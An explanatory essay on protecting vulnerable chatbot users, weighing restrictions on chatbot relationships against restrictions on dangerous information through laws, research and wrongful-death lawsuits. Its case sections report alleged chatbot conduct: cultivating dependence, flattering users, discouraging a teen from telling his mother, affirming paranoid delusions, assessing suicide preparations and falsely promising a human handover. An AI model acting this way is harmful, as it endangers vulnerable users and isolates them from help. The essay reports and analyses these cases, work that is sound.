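# Whether AI safeguards should restrict interaction or information when protecting vulnerable users

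## Two ways to protect a vulnerable chatbot user

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and the characters on Character.AI for company as well as for answers. Some of these users are children, and some are adults in crisis. Most of the safeguards that companies and legislatures have introduced either withhold information on dangerous subjects or limit the kind of relationship that a lonely or distressed person may come to depend on. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about how much to rely on each approach.

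An invented conversation shows how the two ways differ. A 15-year-old asks a chatbot how many days a person can go without food before suffering lasting physical damage. The chatbot gives a figure and explains it. She writes back that she can't talk to anyone at home about eating and that only the chatbot understands. It replies that it does understand and cares about her, and that she can come back whenever she likes.

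An information restriction withholds material on given subjects, such as methods of self-harm, sexual content or, in this case, prolonged fasting. It would change the first reply. The girl would not get a figure, and might instead read that going without food is dangerous at her age, with an offer to explain what a growing body needs. The second reply could stay the same, because a declaration of care contains no dangerous facts.

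An interaction restriction limits how a chatbot relates to a user, including whether it may claim friendship, flatter, or recall personal disclosures. In the second reply, the chatbot would no longer claim to understand her. It would tell her that it is a computer program, respond to what she wrote about eating, and ask whether there is an aunt or a school nurse she could tell. If she came back the next evening, it would not open by asking how things were at home. The first reply could still include the figure, as a physiology textbook does.

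A blunter tool, the access gate, keeps a class of users, usually minors, out of a product or feature altogether. A working gate would have prevented the girl from having any conversation, good or bad. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which hosts character chatbots, would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November of that year. *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (Hinduja, 2026) describes a US Senate bill, the GUARD Act, that would make companies verify that every user of an "AI companion" is an adult and turn minors away. Gates don't keep everyone out, though. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

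Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) make much the same division under different names in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*. They call age gates "locks" and content moderation "blocks", and distinguish both from "relational" measures, which address harmful dynamics between a user and a chatbot.

### Drawing the line inside speech

A human friend shows friendship partly by being there in person, but a text chatbot can only use words. It sends the girl both claims of affection and facts about starvation as text, so any rule about their relationship is mostly a rule about which sentences the model may produce.

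The New York State Senate's bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators could not offer to minors, and nine of them concern outputs. The bill lists outputs that flatter the user or imply a personal relationship in the same grammatical form as outputs that promote or facilitate suicide or disordered eating. The clause on memory, however, bars the use of personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Nobody could detect a breach of that clause from the reply alone, without knowing what the system had stored.

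Rules that restrict information and rules that restrict interaction can both prohibit particular sentences. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine the sentence printed in a reference book. If it would still worry the people who wrote the rule, the rule restricts information. The rule restricts interaction if the sentence would trouble them only when a chatbot says it to someone, such as a child late at night.

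Researchers have tried to measure the relational side. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour in chatbots, classes replies as companionship-reinforcing if they affirm or deepen the user's emotional framing, and as boundary-maintaining if they reassert the model's artificial identity, deflect inappropriate emotional roles or encourage real-world support. All other replies count as neutral. Under this scheme, the chatbot's answer to the girl's second message is companionship-reinforcing, and an interaction restriction would move it into the boundary-maintaining class. Giving the figure for days without food would probably count as neutral, since it answers a request for information and doesn't change the relationship.

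Some replies raise concerns about both information and interaction. If the girl asks whether her plan to skip meals sounds sensible and the chatbot says it does, she gets bad health information. The reply is also an example of what Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. The New York bill's clause on outputs that encourage a minor to keep secrets or avoid seeking help also addresses both concerns, because it covers what the child learns about getting help and who she comes to rely on.

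### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can place a safeguard at several points, from building a model to displaying its reply, and where they place it affects which kind of restriction is practical.

The first way is to train the model. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for answers they judge appropriate, and the resulting behaviour carries over to any product that uses the model. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to shape Claude's responses to suicidal users, drawing on human feedback and on data generated from the company's own ideas about Claude's character. Training can restrict information without making the model refuse outright. Safe completions, a method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, teaches a model to give a partial or high-level answer where the detail could be unsafe. The girl might learn that harm from fasting varies with age and health, without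 being given a threshold. Training can also change how a model treats a person. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care.

System instructions are text that the model receives before the user types anything. A company can rewrite them without retraining the model, so either restriction is easy to add there. But Fraser and colleagues explain that companion apps also use such instructions, combined with retraining, to create lasting, affectionate personas, so the same underlying model might serve as a tutor in one app and a devoted boyfriend in another.

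Filters use a classifier, usually a small AI model, to scan messages as they go in or come out. An input classifier could catch the girl's question, and an output classifier could block the figure before she saw it. Anthropic runs a classifier that flags possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and a banner then points the user to helplines. This is part of a crisis protocol, the steps a service takes when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intent to self-harm.

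Filters suit problems visible in a single message. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that displaces other support or is hard to stop. It may build over weeks of messages that each look ordinary. OpenAI listed long conversations as one area where its safeguards needed strengthening. It later described updates that look for subtle or evolving cues over time and use them to determine when to de-escalate, withhold harmful details or redirect.

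Memory settings control what the chatbot remembers between sessions. With memory off, it would not remember the girl the following evening, but that would not affect whether she could get her figure. Time limits are cruder still, since they cap the amount of interaction regardless of content. Character.AI at first limited under-18s to two hours a day while it phased out open-ended chat. ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions, which OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) presents as a way to keep use intentional. Parents can also set quiet hours, during which a teenager's account does not work.

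The other safeguards depend on the user's age, so companies need some form of age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying how old a user is. They must then decide how to treat users of different ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates age from signals such as the hours when an account is active, how long it has existed and the age its owner stated. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, unhealthy dieting content, and sexual or romantic role play. When confidence is low, the account gets the safer version, and an adult misclassified as a minor can confirm their age with a selfie.

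That list consists mainly of subjects. OpenAI's later teen product, announced in August in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), adds rules about how the chatbot talks: it should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Anthropic uses the same kind of signal to exclude minors. It requires users of Claude.ai to be 18, flags accounts whose owners mention being younger, and disables those it confirms belong to minors. So if the girl said she was 15, ChatGPT would continue under teen rules, while Anthropic would review her Claude.ai account and close it if it confirmed she was a minor.

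### Which products and which users

The girl could be using one of two kinds of chatbot. A companion chatbot is designed to sustain a personal relationship with its user, often through a lasting character. Replika, Nomi and many of the characters on Character.AI are examples. The California Legislature's *SB243* defines companion chatbots by whether they can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles many tasks, and its makers may not have intended it as a confidant.

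Users do not keep to the distinction between companion chatbots and general assistants. In the two best-known teenage deaths in this debate, Sewell Setzer III had talked with a Character.AI companion and Adam Raine with ChatGPT. Hinduja notes that Raine's conversations reportedly began with homework and drifted into confiding over months. He also objects that the GUARD Act's definition of a companion depends partly on whether the user makes emotional disclosures, so an ordinary assistant could become a regulated companion once a teenager types that she had a bad day. The New York bill avoids this problem by covering any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation in natural language, with exemptions for narrow uses such as customer service.

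The term "vulnerable user" covers minors, and also adults whose current condition, such as suicidal distress, raises the risk of harm. A company can attach a user's age to an account, but a person's condition can change within an evening and often shows only in the conversation. Fraser and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on a person's situation, including mental health, isolation and access to support, as well as on age. On that view, a settled 17-year-old revising for a biology exam may need less protection than a 40-year-old whose marriage ended last week, but an age gate would stop only the teenager.

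People also disagree about which signs of danger to look for in a transcript. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed excerpts from young people's real Character.AI chats to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Parents tended to flag single events, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious line, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or sustained dependence. A parent from that study might well have flagged the girl's first question on its own, but an expert would have wanted to know how often she had asked it and how many evenings she had spent like this one. The sample is small, but the difference matters for design because a system that checks one message at a time can act only on single events.

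### How many teenagers, and what the evidence can answer

The nationally representative survey behind the Youth AI Safety Institute's figures found that 77% of American teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% had got emotional support from a chatbot, while Courthouse News reports that 57% had used one to look for information. Hinduja's study put the share turning to conversational AI for emotional support at 49%, but counted only teenagers who use such systems.

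Counts like these show how many people a safeguard would affect, but they are weak evidence on whether chatbots do harm. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students and found that those who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health. Its head of research told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). The students also came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the foundation, so they may not resemble teenagers elsewhere.

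Separating those two explanations takes a controlled experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and compare the results. An ethics board would not readily let them assign a suicidal 15-year-old to the riskier version, so the people most at risk are the hardest to study this way. For them, much of the evidence comes from case reports and court filings. These can trace a conversation message by message and suggest how it went wrong, but because they start from the worst outcomes, they can't show how often those outcomes occur. Fraser and colleagues treat the reported deaths as "sentinel events", which reveal plausible mechanisms without establishing that chatbots cause such deaths in general.

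Company rulebooks describe only how a model should behave, so checking whether it does requires testing the chatbot that the public uses. Usage records can show how often people bring distress to a chatbot without relying on anyone's memory, though the companies hold most of them. Statutes and court decisions determine who must act, who is liable if they don't, and how far a government may dictate what a chatbot says, but a rule that meets all these legal requirements may still do nothing to help the girl.

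## What the reported deaths and lawsuits show

Lawyers write wrongful-death complaints to win cases, but they often have the transcripts, so a complaint can also serve as a case report. The allegations against chatbot companies fall into three kinds. *Information supplied* covers facts, instructions and assessments that a chatbot gave. *Relationship cultivated* covers replies that deepened a user's attachment, endorsed whatever the user felt, or set the chatbot above the people in the user's life. *Help not summoned* covers failures to end the conversation, tell a parent or call for help. Information restrictions address the first kind and interaction restrictions address the second, while the third is a failure of the crisis protocol.

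### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google for wrongful death in October 2024. Her lawyers call the suit the first of its kind in the country, in a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which deals with later cases against OpenAI.

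Garcia alleges that within a few months her son had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He spent long periods talking with characters, especially one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, which exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him. Another claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When he wrote about suicide, the Daenerys character asked whether he had a plan and, Garcia alleges, told him that his doubts were no reason to hold back. In another exchange it begged him not to hurt himself and said it would die if it lost him. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone after trouble at school. He found it on 28 February and told the Daenerys character that he could come home. The character urged him to, and he died soon afterwards.

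Nearly all of Garcia's allegations concern the relationship the app cultivated with her son. Her case does not depend on any fact a character taught him, so a filter on self-harm methods would have changed little. The character's plea for him to stay alive is harder to judge, because it discouraged suicide by claiming to love him, and an interaction restriction would forbid that claim. Garcia also alleges that the app neither alerted his parents nor referred him to a helpline. Character.AI announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide lifeline at about the time she sued.

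Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its characters' output. The company also told reporters that Sewell had rewritten some of the characters' replies to make them explicit. Google denied any part in designing or running the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, and the case was due to go to trial in November 2026. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide how the conversations affected Sewell. Character.AI and Google reached similar agreements with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms.

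### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a Californian, began by asking ChatGPT about geometry and chemistry. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The table below sorts the main exchanges in the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC.

| Date | What the parents allege | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Late autumn 2024 | Adam writes that he feels lonely and empty. ChatGPT explains emotional numbness and invites him to say more, without suggesting a professional. | Relationship; help |
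| December 2024 | He writes that the possibility of suicide calms him. ChatGPT replies that many anxious people find comfort in the same thought. | Relationship; help |
| From January 2025 | ChatGPT answers questions about methods in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources. | Information |
| 22–24 March | He reports two attempts and writes that only ChatGPT knows about them. It thanks him for his trust and advises him on hiding an injury. | All three |
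| 27 March | After a third attempt, ChatGPT calls it wise not to open up to his mother for now. He wants to leave a sign of his plans for someone to find, and it asks him not to. | Relationship; help |
| 4 April | He sends photographs of new injuries. ChatGPT suggests first aid and medical attention, and keeps talking. | Help |
| 6–10 April | ChatGPT praises his plans as if they were literature, tells him he does not owe his parents survival, and offers to help write a note. | Relationship; information |
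| 11 April | He sends a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT assesses whether they would work. | Information; help |

Some of these entries would be hard to place in a single category. An information restriction would cover ChatGPT's offer to help with a note, because the note would be text on a forbidden subject. But ChatGPT also offered to sit with him while he wrote, and that would have to be covered by an interaction restriction.

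The most detailed evidence about the failure to summon help comes from OpenAI's own monitoring. According to Edelson PC, the company's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and that he called it his "primary lifeline". Despite four months of warnings, the system scored his final photograph at 0% for self-harm risk. The parents add that OpenAI could block requests, since ChatGPT refused to reproduce copyrighted books.

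They also argue that the length of the conversations weakened the restriction on information. By their reading of OpenAI's published tests, GPT-4o, which Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in tests with several turns. The day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. If that happened here, the relationship did harm partly by weakening the safeguard on information.

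OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the family had quoted the chats selectively. It also relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The day before he died, Adam wrote in a message that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's first argument.

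The referrals are harder to interpret. The parents do not deny that ChatGPT gave some, but they call them perfunctory and say it repeatedly mentioned a crisis resource and then continued the conversation. A hundred referrals could show persistence, or they could show that the safeguard failed a hundred times and nothing stronger took over. The terms-of-use defence may matter in court, but it is little help in judging the design, because a contract was unlikely to stop a boy in that condition.

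### A death at 23 and a killing in Connecticut

Zane Shamblin's parents sued OpenAI in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of their 23-year-old son. They say ChatGPT had earlier encouraged him to keep his distance from his family. On his last night, by their account, he talked with it for more than four hours, and it mostly affirmed his decision to end his life and gave him a helpline number only late in the conversation. It also allegedly told him that a human would take over, although it had no way to arrange this.

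These allegations concern relationship and help far more than information. Shamblin was an adult, so no age gate or teen setting would have applied to him. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to respond to distress.

Fortune (2025) reported that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. ChatGPT allegedly agreed that she was watching him through a printer and told him he could trust nobody else but it. The chats he posted online contained no discussion of killing anyone, and the estate says OpenAI withheld the full record.

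A filter on violent subjects would have blocked little in those public chats. ChatGPT allegedly failed by repeatedly agreeing with a man's false belief until he held it more firmly. To avoid this, it would have had to disagree with him when he did not want it to.

In another violence case, a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is easier to make when the signs were ambiguous than in a case like Adam Raine's, where the user had announced his intention and the company's own software had flagged it.

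### Eight states sue

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states rely largely on consumer protection law, so they accuse the company of misleading parents and the public, and they use users' conversations with its products as evidence that its assurances were false.

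The states' lawsuits repeat all three kinds of allegation. On information, they cite dangerous medical advice and help with planning violence. On relationship, they allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. On help, the states allege that ChatGPT failed to discourage suicide and violence. The suits also cover children's data and AI agents that escaped their users' control, which have little to do with companionship.

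*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that its age-specific protections are industry-leading and that no system can be perfect. The company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and the teen product it launched in August. Fortune notes that every incident in the suits may predate that product. The states respond that the current version may be no less dangerous. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida filed a similar suit in June.

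### Where the cases stand

The Raine, Shamblin and Adams suits are now part of one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California issued an order joining 12 cases and pausing them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported joining them, while Adam Raine's father and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. On 4 August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

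The group has since grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that at the start of December the families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

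Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss that suit because of the parallel case in California, but he refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His ruling concerned the overlap between the two lawsuits and did not decide whether ChatGPT had fed anyone's delusions. The eight state suits are less than two months old.

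### Which failure mattered most

News reports of Adam's death led with the information ChatGPT allegedly gave him. The Los Angeles Times (2025) opened its account of the lawsuit with the claim that ChatGPT had told him about methods, including the one he used. Joe Patrice, in Above the Law's *ChatGPT Suicide Suit*, considers that emphasis a mistake. He calls the technical answers "a red herring" because Adam's questions read like search queries that he could have answered elsewhere and that a mystery novelist might also ask. He finds ChatGPT's responses to a child's despair "far more troubling".

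Patrice defends one of the ChatGPT replies to Adam that reporters quoted most often, in which it declined to call suicidal feelings irrational or cowardly, because professionals don't tell depressed people that they are irrational cowards either. He thinks the harm came from the chatbot being the only voice in the conversation, which made it almost certain that Adam would not turn to people who could physically help him. On that account, a sentence that is acceptable from a counsellor, who can pick up a phone, can be dangerous from software that is a boy's only confidant.

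The argument that the information is a distraction is strongest for the early questions. Libraries already hold general facts about methods, and refusing them to everyone would inconvenience many people for an uncertain gain. The argument is much weaker for the last weeks, when ChatGPT did something no library does: it assessed a particular boy's own preparations from his photographs, after he had told it what they were for. The answers became more dangerous because of what he had confided, so the relationship and the information cannot be weighed as separate causes.

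The parents rely on both. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT "wasn't just providing information" but cultivating a relationship that drew Adam away from his family. What they first asked the court to order is more one-sided. The list, which Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* reproduces, includes:

- refusals of questions about methods that users cannot get around
- an automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods
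- reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
- age verification, parental consent and parental controls
- prominent warnings about psychological dependency

Only the last item on the list deals directly with the user's relationship with ChatGPT, and it would require only a label. Nothing on the list would stop ChatGPT from calling itself a teenager's friend. This may be because a judge can more easily enforce a ban on answering certain questions than a ban on seeming to care.

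The failure to get Adam help could also be considered the most important one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family argues in its complaint that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, directed Adam to safety resources and flagged his messages for human review. An alert to his parents in March might have worked even if every earlier reply had stayed the same. But OpenAI would have needed to know whom to contact and to act on signals that also produce false alarms.

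The four cases count against relying on information restrictions alone. In Garcia, Shamblin and Adams, the alleged harm came mainly from the user's attachment to the chatbot or the chatbot's agreement with the user, and a perfect block on method details would have left most of the conversation intact. Such a block would have removed the most in Raine, where the chatbot gave technical answers, but it would have left the chatbot's advice that Raine not confide in his mother.

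### What complaints leave out

Hyperdimensional considers the facts alleged in Raine damaging to OpenAI, but warns that the complaint gives only one side of the story. The complaint rarely mentions ChatGPT's attempts to direct Adam to help and quotes none of them at length, though there were probably many. Some of the complaint's numbers also need careful reading. Edelson PC reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. A reply that names a suicide helpline presumably counts as a mention, so the total may include responsible replies as well as harmful ones.

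The number of lawsuits also overstates how much independent evidence there is. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight state complaints share lawyers and large identical passages. The memorandum that seven other plaintiffs filed in California lists the same five design faults as the Raine complaint, from "persistent memory" to round-the-clock availability, in almost the same words. Legal strategy may explain part of the emphasis on relationships. The lawyers who wrote that memorandum set out to apply product liability law, which covers design defects. An affectionate persona is easier to present as a design choice than a fact about medicine is.

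The 33 lawsuits cannot show whether suicides among chatbot users have risen or fallen. They leave out any teenager who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, took its advice and spoke to his mother, because he has no reason to sue. They may also leave out deaths that nobody has connected with a chatbot, since parents who never found the chats would not know to sue. Adam's parents learned of his chats only by searching his devices after he died. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and some people in a group that large would die by suicide in any week even if chatbots did not exist.

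Without a comparison group, even a precise record can support competing explanations. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. His parents attribute the rise to OpenAI's February change to its self-harm rules, but his use might have risen just as much under the old rules if his depression was deepening.

Medical history is also weak evidence of whether a chatbot caused a death, though both sides use it. OpenAI cites Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts as evidence that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Tech Justice Law (2026) represents the family of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, and cites his lack of any history of mental illness as evidence that ChatGPT caused his death. But a chatbot can worsen an existing illness, and a teenager with no diagnosis may have been ill without anyone knowing.

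## The arguments for restricting interaction and for restricting information

The case for restricting interaction, and leaving information mostly alone, rests on four premises:

1. The harm that chatbots do to vulnerable users usually builds over many exchanges.
2. No single message need be harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous material will miss the harm.
3. The facts that such a filter would catch are available elsewhere.
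4. Young people have an interest in reaching facts about their health, their bodies and their rights.

If all four hold, a safeguard does more good, with fewer drawbacks, when it limits how the chatbot relates to the user than when it limits what information the chatbot gives. People who favour restricting information reply that some facts are too dangerous to give a person in crisis, even if they are easy to find elsewhere, and that nobody can write a workable rule about a relationship.

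### Harm without a harmful message

Fraser and colleagues defend the first two premises. They argue that companion chatbots work through private, persistent conversations and that the harms rarely come from isolated statements. Users gradually become dependent and lose human relationships, and blocking categories of content is too blunt to address either problem.

An interviewee in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) told her AI companion that she planned to wear a dress to a party, and it told her not to because the dress didn't look good. A filter would remove nothing from that reply, which is worrying only as part of a possessive pattern.

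*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that signs of such patterns are spread thinly across users' messages. The researchers analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role play. Annotators looked for 14 user behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. At least one appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations, or about 12, so at least 60 contained a warning sign but no visible harm. A safeguard that reacted to every sign would therefore interrupt many people who seemed to be doing fine. The researchers recommend graduated responses to signs that recur and combine. Their volunteers were all adults, so the figures may not hold for teenagers.

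In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, argues for regulating the relationship between users and AI companions. She starts from the human drive to attach. In the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments, infant monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy for 15 hours a day, even when a bare wire dummy supplied their milk. Children, too, will attach to almost any consistent caregiver. Attachment comforts people but also makes them vulnerable, since an insult from a partner hurts more than one from a stranger. Family law therefore supports good relationships and intervenes in abusive ones, especially where one side holds more power. Huntington sees the same imbalance between a user and the company that designs a companion to encourage attachment. She argues that if the state doesn't regulate, it leaves the power with the company.

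Family law doesn't regulate friendship, though, and many AI companions resemble friends more than spouses or parents. Huntington replies that she is borrowing the state's reasons for acting, not its exact rules, and that family law has widened before, when domestic violence protections spread from spouses to dating partners. Her reply justifies intervention better than it identifies what to prohibit. Only a minority of US states explicitly regulate emotional abuse between partners, partly because it is hard to define. She suggests light measures for adults, such as warning labels and crisis pop-ups. For minors, she would consider age limits or design rules that make a chatbot seem less human.

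*Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies this argument to chatbot design. The group wants Congress to require a default under which a minor's chatbot identifies itself as an automated system, keeps an informational tone, and expresses no emotion or lasting commitment. A verified guardian could change the setting. Minors could still use the chatbot for information. Under this default alone, the chatbot would not tell the 15-year-old who asked about going without food that it cares about her, but it could still give her the figure she asked for.

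Fraser and colleagues call age gates and content moderation necessary but not sufficient, and they accept special treatment for material on suicide, self-harm and violence. They want moderation to adjust a chatbot's tone and pacing to reduce dependency before it blocks anything. They expect reminders that a chatbot is not human to help little, because people can know this and still feel attached. Since companies profit from that attachment, Fraser and colleagues also want enforceable accountability and an open-ended duty of care.

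*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warns that companies facing such a vague duty would overcorrect and cut off useful material on mental health, eating disorders and sexuality. If so, a duty meant to improve relationships would end up restricting information, because dropping a topic is the easiest way for a company to show that it has acted. Fraser and colleagues suggest that regulators and industry develop guidance together, and that familiar legal standards such as reasonableness could limit the duty. That would reduce the uncertainty, but a cautious company might still drop the topic.

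### One search away

ITIF argues that because people are free to search the internet for financial, legal and medical information, they should also be free to have a chatbot synthesise it for them. It does not extend this argument to methods of self-harm, and it would put extra restrictions on general-purpose chatbots that have not met standards for handling suicidal conversations.

It also points out that many young people use chatbots to talk privately about sexuality, health and relationships, which they may feel unsafe discussing in person. Under a rule against "sexual conversations", a company has to decide whether a question about sexual orientation counts, and a company that fears liability will probably refuse to answer. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, which developed its recommendations with young people, wants the government to prioritize restricting human-like features instead. It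 warns that bans and age gates may take agency from young people without giving companies a reason to improve their designs.

These are good reasons to keep facts about puberty or contraception available to teenagers, but much weaker reasons to provide details whose main use is self-injury. The reply to the argument that such details are available elsewhere is that a chatbot adds something to them that a search engine does not.

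A chatbot can tailor information to the user. Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, told Euronews (2025) that ChatGPT turns information into "a bespoke plan for the individual", and that people see it as a trusted companion.

A chatbot can also lead a user further into a subject by encouraging the next question. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes a 2025 test in which researchers posed as three teenagers and sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, 20 times each. They judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful, and 47% of the harmful replies offered follow-up suggestions. The percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots because CCDH chose the prompts and the model is now old, but the test does show that this can happen.

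Finally, a chatbot removes the delay of searching. A teenager interviewed for *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) said that searching while anxious would be "a lot of work". That work might slow someone looking for a dangerous detail, but the teenager was talking about looking for help, and the same work keeps people from finding it. An information restriction therefore has to remove the dangerous detail while keeping support quick to find. Whether the delay added by the restriction saves lives is an empirical question.

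Of these three additions, tailoring depends partly on what the user has disclosed, and encouragement is a way of relating to her. The reply to the availability argument therefore also supports some limits on interaction.

If the availability of substitutes defeated the case for restricting information, it would also defeat the case for restricting interaction, which is more than supporters of the availability argument want. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* warns that restrictions may push children towards offshore services, or towards models they can run on their own computers. A teenager whose favourite character turns formal can look for another app, just as she can look for another source of a fact. The value of either kind of restriction depends on how hard the substitute is to reach and whether it is worse.

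### The case for withholding facts

When a relationship does harm over months, a parent or friend has some time to notice, but a specific detail can matter within minutes to someone who has already decided to act. Refusing to provide it then may help even if the company handled the preceding months badly.

Developers can also define and test a topic more easily than a relationship. Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) describes a study in which 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated 30 questions about suicide by how much an answer could contribute to self-harm. The researchers then put each question to three chatbots 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*. They did poorly between the extremes,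 and the odds of a direct answer did not differ statistically between very-low-risk and high-risk questions. So even a well-studied topic is clearly defined only at its extremes. Repeating a set question also can't show how a chatbot would answer it after a user has confided in it for weeks.

Nguyen and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim that nobody can test a relationship. Openly available language models satisfactorily detected 12 of the study's 14 overreliance behaviours in at least one set-up, judged against human annotators, although some behaviours came from too few users to generalise. But the researchers coded what users did, so a detector could flag that a man is growing dependent without showing which of the chatbot's sentences ought to change. An information rule avoids this problem because the test identifies the passage that the company needs to remove.

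Supporters of information restrictions can also argue that warmth keeps a person in crisis talking. If a chatbot turns formal as soon as a user mentions suicide, the user may close the app with nobody else to turn to. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uses a coding scheme in which warmth and crisis support overlap closely. It classifies a chatbot's statement that it is here and staying as a human-like stance, and a request to keep talking to it as safety planning. "I'm staying right here, so keep talking to me" would receive both codes. A strict interaction restriction would remove the first half of that sentence, but an information restriction would allow all of it.

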